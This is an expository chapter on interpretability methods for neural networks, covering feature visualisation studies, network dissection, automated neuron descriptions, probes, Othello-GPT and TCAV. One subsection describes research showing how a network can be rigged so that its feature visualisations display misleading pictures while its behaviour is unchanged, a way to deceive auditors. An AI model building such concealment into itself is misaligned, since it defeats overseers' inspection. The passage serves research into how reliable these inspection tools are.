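One can test the pictures by asking people to predict a unit's response from them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and others that activated it weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly, a choice they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

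Synthetic images helped participants, but photographs from the dataset, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with images from the 2017 synthesis method and 92% with photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. It also tested the common practice of showing a single strongly activating image, and accuracy was 65% with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

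This task might favour photographs, because participants can succeed by matching whole scenes without knowing what in them activates the unit. To address this, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to activate, they should help participants on this second task more than photographs do.

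The study had 323 online participants, and each saw only one kind of reference image. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images and 60% with no reference images. It was 66% or 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Synthetic images may still isolate causes, but if so, this gave participants no measurable advantage over photographs.

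*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the task of choosing between two whole photographs to 767 units in nine networks, and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network, with accuracies of around 80%. Larger networks and larger training sets did not make units easier to predict. Synthetic images worked better for a network trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, which fits the explanation of the noise, but photographs still helped far more.

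Fel and his co-authors tested MACO by giving 174 people a version of the covered-square task, with class units from three networks. People did significantly better with MACO images than with images from the 2017 method, which did not help significantly more than seeing no images. The study had no condition with photographs, so it does not show whether MACO images help as much as photographs do.

### Networks that produce misleading pictures

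In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) consider a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant inputs. They built networks where this happens.

Their first method uses a small circuit. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. Add a classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, including the noise at the start of a search. With a very large constant k, the circuit computes in effect

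A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, the first term is zero and A equals F. During synthesis, the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues changed InceptionV1 so that the visualisation of each unit in the last layer showed the picture for a different unit. In another version, the visualisations showed patterns such as the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E is right more than 99% of the time.

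The second method needs no classifier. The researchers added units with biases so negative that no photograph activates them. Synthetic images normally produce much higher activations than photographs, high enough to activate the added units, which then dominate the picture. In one layer of another network, all 512 units gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

Unaltered models also respond unusually strongly to synthetic images. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a region that responds to faces, the model predicted about four times as much activity for their images as for a real photograph of a face.

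A company could use such tricks to hide something from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues did not think this very likely. They were more concerned with whether ordinary networks also process synthetic images differently from photographs. In every layer of an unaltered InceptionV1, they compared the activations for a synthetic image of each class with those for real photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic image of a cat were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

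This is strong evidence against treating such a picture as a typical example of what the network processes. But it covers only one synthesis method and only class units, and a picture for a hidden unit might do better. VITAL should also do better because it is designed to match the activations of real images in earlier layers, so passing this check would be weak evidence in its favour.

Geirhos and his co-authors also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and where they occur, guarantees very little about the rest of the function. Consider two units with a single input x between 0 and 1, whose activations are x⁵⁰ and x^0.02. Both activations rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so their visualisations are identical. At x = 0.5, however, the first is almost 0 and the second is about 0.99. The theorem shows that for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the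 visualisations can guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint between the two extremes. This rules out a guarantee for an unknown network, but the visualisations can still be useful in practice, as the participants who scored 82% show. The researchers recommend using them to explore a network and suggest hypotheses, and confirming those hypotheses with other methods.

### One neuron, several meanings

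Dataset examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were different in each dataset. Among questions from Quora, they asked about the meanings of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. A researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have found a clear pattern and given the neuron a wrong, or at best incomplete, name.

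To see how common this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or chosen at random. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and 14% of the randomly chosen sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. The top examples for random directions had a pattern about as often as those for neurons, in 82% of sets. That may be because these "neurons" are entries in BERT's final list of numbers, not MLP neurons, so there is less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

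Bolukbasi and his co-authors suggest three causes. Each dataset covers a narrow range of sentences, and BERT places these ranges in largely separate regions of its activation space. Within a region, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other. People are also quick to see patterns. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of the sets, and another found more than one per set.

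They did find some directions with a consistent meaning. They ranked sentences by a neuron's value and counted how often common words appeared at each level. In the Quora questions, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 28% of the neuron-word pairs. This held across all four datasets for 1.9% of the pairs, which is small but far above chance. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

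### The case for synthesis

The BERT result makes the original argument for synthesis look stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had said that dataset examples may be less helpful for understanding how a model will behave on different data. In all the human studies, both the reference photographs and the photographs participants judged came from ImageNet. The studies therefore show that photographs are better guides than synthesized images to more photographs of the same kind. They do not test inputs unlike anything in the dataset, where synthesis ought to help most.

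Fel and his co-authors also attribute the poor results partly to unrealistic images, which MACO improves, and partly to the use of synthetic images on their own. They recommend showing these images alongside other explanations, but the 2021 study offers little support for this, because mixing photographs with synthetic images produced no gain. Fel's team adds that a visualisation may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature. If so, realism can conflict with finding faults, and a method that does well in a rating study could be the wrong one for an audit.

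### Weaker activations

Nearly every real input activates a unit less than the inputs in these pictures do. Borowski and colleagues observed that a feature that produces only 70% of a unit's maximum activation may never appear among the top examples. For example, if a unit responded most strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars, the top nine photographs could all be of cats.

In their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues measured how much this matters. For two networks, they kept the same top reference images but asked participants to judge less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, but in a dataset of a million images, about ten thousand would activate it more. With photographs as references, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.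 With synthetic images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance at the 99th percentile, and the lower percentiles were not tested.

Zhou and colleagues propose weighting images by activation rather than discarding every image below a threshold. They multiply the probability of each image by exp(βs), where s is its activation and β sets how strongly activation affects the weight. Suppose 90% of images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give 1, and 1% give 2. A threshold just below 2 keeps only the last group. If β is set so that each extra point of activation multiplies an image's weight by ten, the three groups have total weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1, so about a third of the sample comes from each. In their experiments on DINOv3, though, they tuned every method to reach roughly the activation of the top four photographs, so the ratings provide little evidence about weaker responses.

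A simpler remedy is to look at photographs that activate the unit to different degrees, but it is unclear how weak an activation to include. In the 2023 study, the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly towards the highest values, with no gap between the images a unit responds to and the rest.

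## Can a unit be matched to a human concept?

Someone who looks at the images that activate a unit still has to decide what the images have in common, which is slow for thousands of units and, as the BERT study showed, easy to get wrong. Network dissection automates the decision by comparing each unit with a long list of concepts and naming it after the best match. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the method for convolutional networks in *Network Dissection* (2017), and Bau and colleagues extended it in a 2020 study of individual units.

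### Network dissection step by step

The 2020 version works as follows:

1. Run the network on many images, record the unit's activation at every position, and find the threshold that only the top 1% of these activations exceed. (The 2017 version used the top 0.5%.)
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These form the unit's active region.
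3. For each concept, obtain a mask that marks the pixels showing it. In 2017 the masks came from Broden, a collection of labelled images covering 1,197 concepts. In 2020 a segmentation model, which is a network trained to label pixels, produced masks for 1,825.
4. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) across all the images: the number of pixels in both the active region and the mask, divided by the number in at least one of them.
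5. Label the unit with the highest-scoring concept, and count it as a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 4%.

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, trees cover 300, and the two overlap on 40. The union is 100 + 300 − 40 = 360 pixels, so the IoU is 40/360, or 11%. The unit easily counts as a tree detector, although 60 of its 100 active pixels are not on trees.

Scores are low partly because the first step limits them. A unit that is active at 1% of positions can score at most 10% on a concept that covers 10% of them, even if every active position falls on the concept. If the concept covers more than a quarter of positions, the unit's score cannot exceed the 4% cut-off. The threshold also favours narrow labels. If a unit responds to all trees, which cover 10% of positions, but most strongly to palm trees, which cover 1%, then "palm tree" could score 100% while "tree" could not exceed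 10%.

The masks add errors, because the segmentation model had an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects. An IoU of 9% therefore understates how well a unit matches its concept. Units that respond to something missing from the list also score badly, however clear their meaning is, as the 2017 paper acknowledged. In the same paper, people judged whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. Among units that people could interpret, they accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of labels written by other people.

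### Object units in a scene classifier

The 2020 study focused on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on 1.8 million photographs to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Although its training data had no object labels, units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

Unit 150 matched airplanes, with an IoU of 9.0%. Some of the scene classes, such as "runway" and "hangar", involve aviation, but their photographs do not always contain an airplane. To check the label, the researchers used photographs from ImageNet, a separate dataset, and classified a photograph as showing an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation exceeded a fixed value. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on photographs with airplanes and on those without. Guessing would give 50%.

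They then used ablation to find out whether the network relied on such units. They set each of the layer's 512 units to zero in turn and ranked the units by how much this reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing groups of units had these effects on photographs not used for the ranking:

| Units removed | Balanced accuracy, ski resort | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
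|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes gave similar results. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced balanced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

This is good evidence that the network recognises each kind of scene mainly through a few units in this layer. It is weaker evidence that the units' labels are correct, because the researchers chose the units by their effect on the class, so the claim that one of the four responds to snow still depends on its IoU.

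An experiment with adversarial examples supports the labels but also shows their limits. The researchers altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in the units for beds, heads and sofas. These changes help explain the mistake, but the picture contained no bed, so the label "responds to beds" was accurate only for ordinary photographs.

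### Object units in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also dissected generative adversarial networks, image generators that had learned from unlabeled photographs. In such a network, a unit activates before the picture is produced, so a unit that matches trees helps draw trees rather than detect them.

In a network that generated pictures of churches, researchers removed the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them. The researchers then set 20 door units to high activations at chosen positions. This added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one, but almost never to trees or the sky.

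These experiments test the labels more directly than the ski resort experiment does, because the researchers chose units by their match to a concept and then measured the effect on that concept. They also show that a unit's label can be right even if other units also represent the concept. Nearly half the tree pixels remained, and in a network that generated kitchens, a unit that matched windows was inactive in some pictures with large windows, so other units can probably produce windows too.

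### Does rotating the units destroy the match?

Some earlier researchers had concluded that single units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. The 2017 study tested this by rotating a layer's activations. For example, rotating the activations a and b of two units by 45 degrees replaces them with 0.71a + 0.71b and 0.71b − 0.71a. Adjusting the next layer's weights to match keeps the network's outputs the same.

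Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reports that ten repetitions on each of two networks also reduced the number of matches. The researchers then retrained the later layers on either the original or the rotated activations. Accuracy was almost the same, at 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

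So the match between units and concepts is not a by-product of accuracy. Single units in these networks are also much easier to interpret than random directions, which is not true of BERT's final list of numbers. But the experiment tested only random directions, and carefully chosen ones might match concepts better than units do.

Which concepts the units match also depends on what the network learned to do. Zhou and colleagues found almost no colour units in a network that was trained to add colour to grey photographs and had never received colour as an input.

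### Descriptions without a fixed list

Two methods from 2022 removed the need for a labelled mask for every concept. MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), writes a short phrase about the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions highlighted. Its training data came from people who had described such sets of images for 20,000 units. MILAN looks for the description d with the highest value of

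log p(d | images) − 0.2 log p(d).

The first term is high if a person would be likely to describe these regions with d. The second lowers the score of phrases that people use for many units, which favours specific descriptions.

On four networks left out of MILAN's training, its descriptions matched human ones more closely than network dissection's did. Some were still badly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a unit for brass instruments. Hernandez and colleagues treated the agreement scores as a basic check and argued that the real test was whether the descriptions were useful.

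One of their tests used a classifier trained on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. The classifier was right on 58.8% of new photographs with a randomly chosen class name written on them, compared with 69.9% of photographs without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, whereas a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers had used photographs with misleading text to decide how many units to delete. When they decided without such photographs, the gain was 3.1 points.

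*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units with words using CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The method first uses CLIP to score every image in a dataset against every word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It then records a unit's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best fit the pattern of activations, giving most weight to images that activate the unit strongly. Labelling all the units in five layers of a large classifier took four minutes.

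The correct names of output units are known, because they are the names of the classes. With the same images and list of concepts, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of the output units in a scene classifier and network dissection for 44%. For hidden units, Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's descriptions a good match for 65.5% of 500 chosen at random. But CLIP-Dissect uses only one number per image, so it cannot distinguish which of two things activates a unit if they always appear together. Network dissection can distinguish them if they occupy different pixels.

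### Language models that describe neurons

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI used one language model to describe the neurons of another. The method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, together with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
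3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

The researchers did this for all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. Over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the "vast majority" scored poorly. In one layer the average was 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). When the researchers adjusted directions in that layer to make them easier to describe, the average rose to 0.718, which suggests that part of the difficulty came from using single neurons.

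Even an accurate description of this kind covers only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might help the model start the next word with a capital letter or count sentences.

Despite the low scores, researchers have widely adopted and extended the approach, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

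### High scores for wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron (precision), and 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description (recall). One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, activated on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" but not on "Thursday". The researchers also found no evidence that GPT-2 XL used the neurons to represent the concepts in their descriptions.

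The original researchers' choice of test passages made the high scores possible. They based each score on ten passages, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" would reveal the error. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so the wrong description will almost always get a perfect score.

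*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines the problem for 18 scoring methods. It illustrates the problem with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that activates only on pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

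If a unit responds to pets, the description "animal" gets the same recall as "pet", and "dog" gets the same precision. Only IoU scores "pet" above both. Researchers often ask people whether a description fits a unit's top images, but this measures only recall, so it accepts descriptions that are too broad.

Their two sanity checks generalise this example. Both start from a correct description. The first removes the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it, and the second adds the label to random other inputs until twice as many have it. A sound scoring method should give a lower score in both cases. Five methods passed, meaning the score fell for more than 90% of units: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation passed when the inputs were a random sample, but with the mixture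 of top and random inputs that Bills and colleagues had used, adding false labels lowered the score for only 60% of real units.

IoU's success supports network dissection's method of comparing regions with masks, but the 1% threshold still causes problems. The researchers describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

A second 2025 study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues), used human ratings to estimate how well descriptions correlate with activations over a whole dataset, for 100 units in each of two image classifiers. The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of only 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. MAIA, an agent that uses a language model to run its own experiments with images, had 0.12. The researchers suggest that methods based on language models do worse partly because they concentrate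 on the highest activations, which makes their descriptions too narrow. Members of the same group developed the two leading methods, so an independent replication would be valuable, but their involvement is less likely to explain why the correlations were low for every method.

### How much the test itself matters

By 2026, researchers were mostly using description scores to compare sparse autoencoders, whose learned features can be described in the same way as neurons. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the text, the random choice of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and how the descriptions were worded. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of autoencoder did. In one small model, the choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variation in the score based on predicting activations, while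 the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best features in one random selection of passages overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Researchers who select individual features by score may therefore be choosing them largely by luck.

In another common test, called fuzzing, a language model reads a description and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that, in passages prepared by a widely used program, the number of marks indicated the correct answer. Passages that did not activate the feature had 3.6 marked tokens on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number the program put in non-activating passages, achieved a balanced accuracy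 of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions. Without that number, a similar rule still reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

The result means that a high fuzzing score alone is poor evidence for a description, and Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description. Chen did not find that the language models had used the cue, or that published rankings were wrong. In a separate test on passages cut at random points, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among the features.

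## Can a chosen concept be read out of a layer?

Network dissection is a way to find a concept that fits a given unit. A researcher who already has a concept in mind, such as "verb" or "striped", can instead test whether any combination of a layer's units encodes it. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that learns to predict the concept from the layer's activations.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described the method for image classifiers:

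1. Run a trained network on labelled inputs and record a layer's activations, h, for each one.
2. Fit a linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), that turns h into a probability for each label. Only W and b change, and the network's own weights stay fixed.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on inputs held back from the fitting.
4. Repeat this for the other layers.

Each row of the probe's weight matrix W is a direction in the layer that corresponds to one label. The probe scores each label by taking the dot product of the layer's activations with that direction and adding a constant, then chooses the label with the highest score. Fitting the probe cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution, so an unlucky starting point does not explain a poor result.

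Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50 for the 1,000 classes it had learned to recognise. The probe's error fell almost without interruption, from 99% at the input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each channel over the whole image. This leaves only three numbers at the input and 2,048 after the last block, so part of the improvement may come from having more numbers to work with. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% across six blocks that all had 1,024 channels.

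A later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layers it depends on, but its information is easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as rows of computer code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from it.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

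A probe can be accurate even if the network did not learn the property in training. In a small network for handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that layers with random, untrained weights reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A flexible probe trained on enough labelled examples may also learn to compute the property from whatever information the activations contain.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by memorising. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.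 Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on real tags but far better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, and barely more accurate than on a version of ELMo with untrained layers (96.3%). But its selectivity was 31.4 on the second layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the untrained layers and the first layer depend more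 on recognising individual words than probes on the second layer do.

Control tasks are useful for choosing a probe, but selectivity is not a pure measure of what a layer encodes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation cannot help with the control task when the labels are random. Each word always gets the same random label, so a layer that makes words easier to recognise can also make the control task easier. A layer can therefore have low selectivity because it encodes word identity well, even if it also encodes parts of speech well.

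Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send the tags to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct tag a probability of p, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits. When p is 0.9, that is 0.15 bits, compared with 5.5 bits to send one of 45 tags without a probe. But Bob needs the same probe to decode the message, so a fair count has to include the bits needed to convey it.

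One way to include it is online coding. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags without a probe. She and Bob fit identical probes to those tags, use them to encode the next block, refit them on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible tags and t₁ tags in the first block,

description length = t₁ log₂ K − the sum of log₂ p over all later tags,

where each p comes from a probe fitted only to earlier blocks. If the layer encodes a property simply, a few examples are enough to predict the rest and the message is short.

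On ELMo's first layer, a probe predicted 97.5% of real tags and 91.9% of random ones. The description lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word representations below that layer, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), but the random tags still took 302 kilobits and the real ones 173. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on these representations and found higher accuracy for the random tags in eight of them, but shorter description lengths for the real tags in all ten. A second coding method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

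Description length distinguishes a regular pattern from memorised labels without a search for the right probe. But neither description length nor selectivity shows whether the network uses the property. Finding that out requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which removes the property from the activations and tests whether the output changes.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

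In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of all the discs on the board.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was a list of squares, such as "E3", in the order of play, so it was never given the rules or the layout of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not have memorised the games, because when the researchers left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four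 possible, the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then probed each layer for whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong on 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. The best probe with a hidden layer was wrong on 1.7%, compared with about 25% for the untrained network. They concluded that the model represented the board, but non-linearly.

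In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, so black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. Their linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75.0% accuracy, while those for mine, yours and empty reached 99.6%.

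Relabelling can make such a difference because a disc's colour is not a linear function of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black when m and t are equal. If a layer encodes m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can compute only a weighted sum of them, am + bt + c. To detect black discs, this sum must be positive for (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first two values add up to 2c, and so do the last two, so c would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with one hidden layer can compute colour from m and t, which is why the non-linear probes succeeded.

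About 53% of the squares in Li's data were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and chose black or white at random for the rest would be right about 76% of the time, so the linear probes for black and white had apparently learned little about colour.

Both teams also showed that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations, for example to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing legal move and each illegal one as an error. The intervention reduced the average from 2.72 errors per position to 0.10. Li's team had used a more complicated method, adjusting the activations until the output of their non-linear probe changed to a different colour. Even on boards that could not occur in a legal game,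 this reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

The board does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. The model may use simpler rules when few squares are empty.

The first team's linear result was correct for the labels they had chosen, which were the obvious ones for a person looking at a board. The main lesson for anyone using probes is that a failed probe shows only that one way of describing the property did not work, and another may.

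### Features that are not single directions

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode features as directions in their activations. Nanda and colleagues trace it to work by Tomáš Mikolov and others in 2013, and still called it controversial in 2023. One reason it might hold is that every unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so the unit can easily pick out any feature encoded as a direction. Othello-GPT looked like a counterexample until the relabelling.

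Whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity one considers natural. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the second description may suit the calculation better.

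Some features can't be described naturally with a single direction. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in circles. Linear probes could detect every day without revealing the circle. If the seven days lie evenly on a circle of radius 1, projecting them onto the direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the others. A threshold of 0.8 would detect Monday perfectly, and six more probes could do the same for the other days.

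Hewitt and Liang may have found another exception. When they probed ELMo for which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, probes with hidden layers were the most accurate, even after adjustment for selectivity. They took this as a sign that simpler probes could not extract some of the information about sentence structure. This is weaker evidence than the circles, since a different choice of labels might let simpler probes extract that information here too.

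### How much does a concept matter to a class?

A probe shows that a layer encodes stripes, but not whether stripes make the network more likely to answer "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method to test this, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV).

The user collects images that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the concept. For each photograph x of a zebra, TCAV then computes the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations, and from it the directional derivative

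S(x) = gradient at x · v.

For a photograph x, S(x) is how fast the network's zebra score would rise if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction of stripes. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose a layer has two units, the direction for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five photographs of zebras with these invented gradients:

| Photograph | Gradient | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0.8, −0.6) |
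|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Four of the five derivatives along the stripes direction are positive, so the score is 0.8. The second photograph counts as much as the first, although its derivative is a tenth as large.

The last column shows why a high score is not enough. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the one for stripes and might mean nothing, but it also scores 0.8. Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction many times, typically 500, with a different set of random images each time. A meaningless direction is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so its scores should average about 0.5. They keep a concept only if a statistical test shows that its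 average score differs from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer of an image classifier.

A TCAV score describes a whole class, but it is built from explanations of single predictions. Each derivative measures the slope at one photograph, as a saliency map does, but with respect to a concept instead of pixels. The score therefore has the same weaknesses as gradients. In the earlier lifeboat example, the gradient for water is zero at every picture without water. "Water" would therefore have a TCAV score of 0 for a collection of museum photographs, even though adding enough water raises the lifeboat score considerably.

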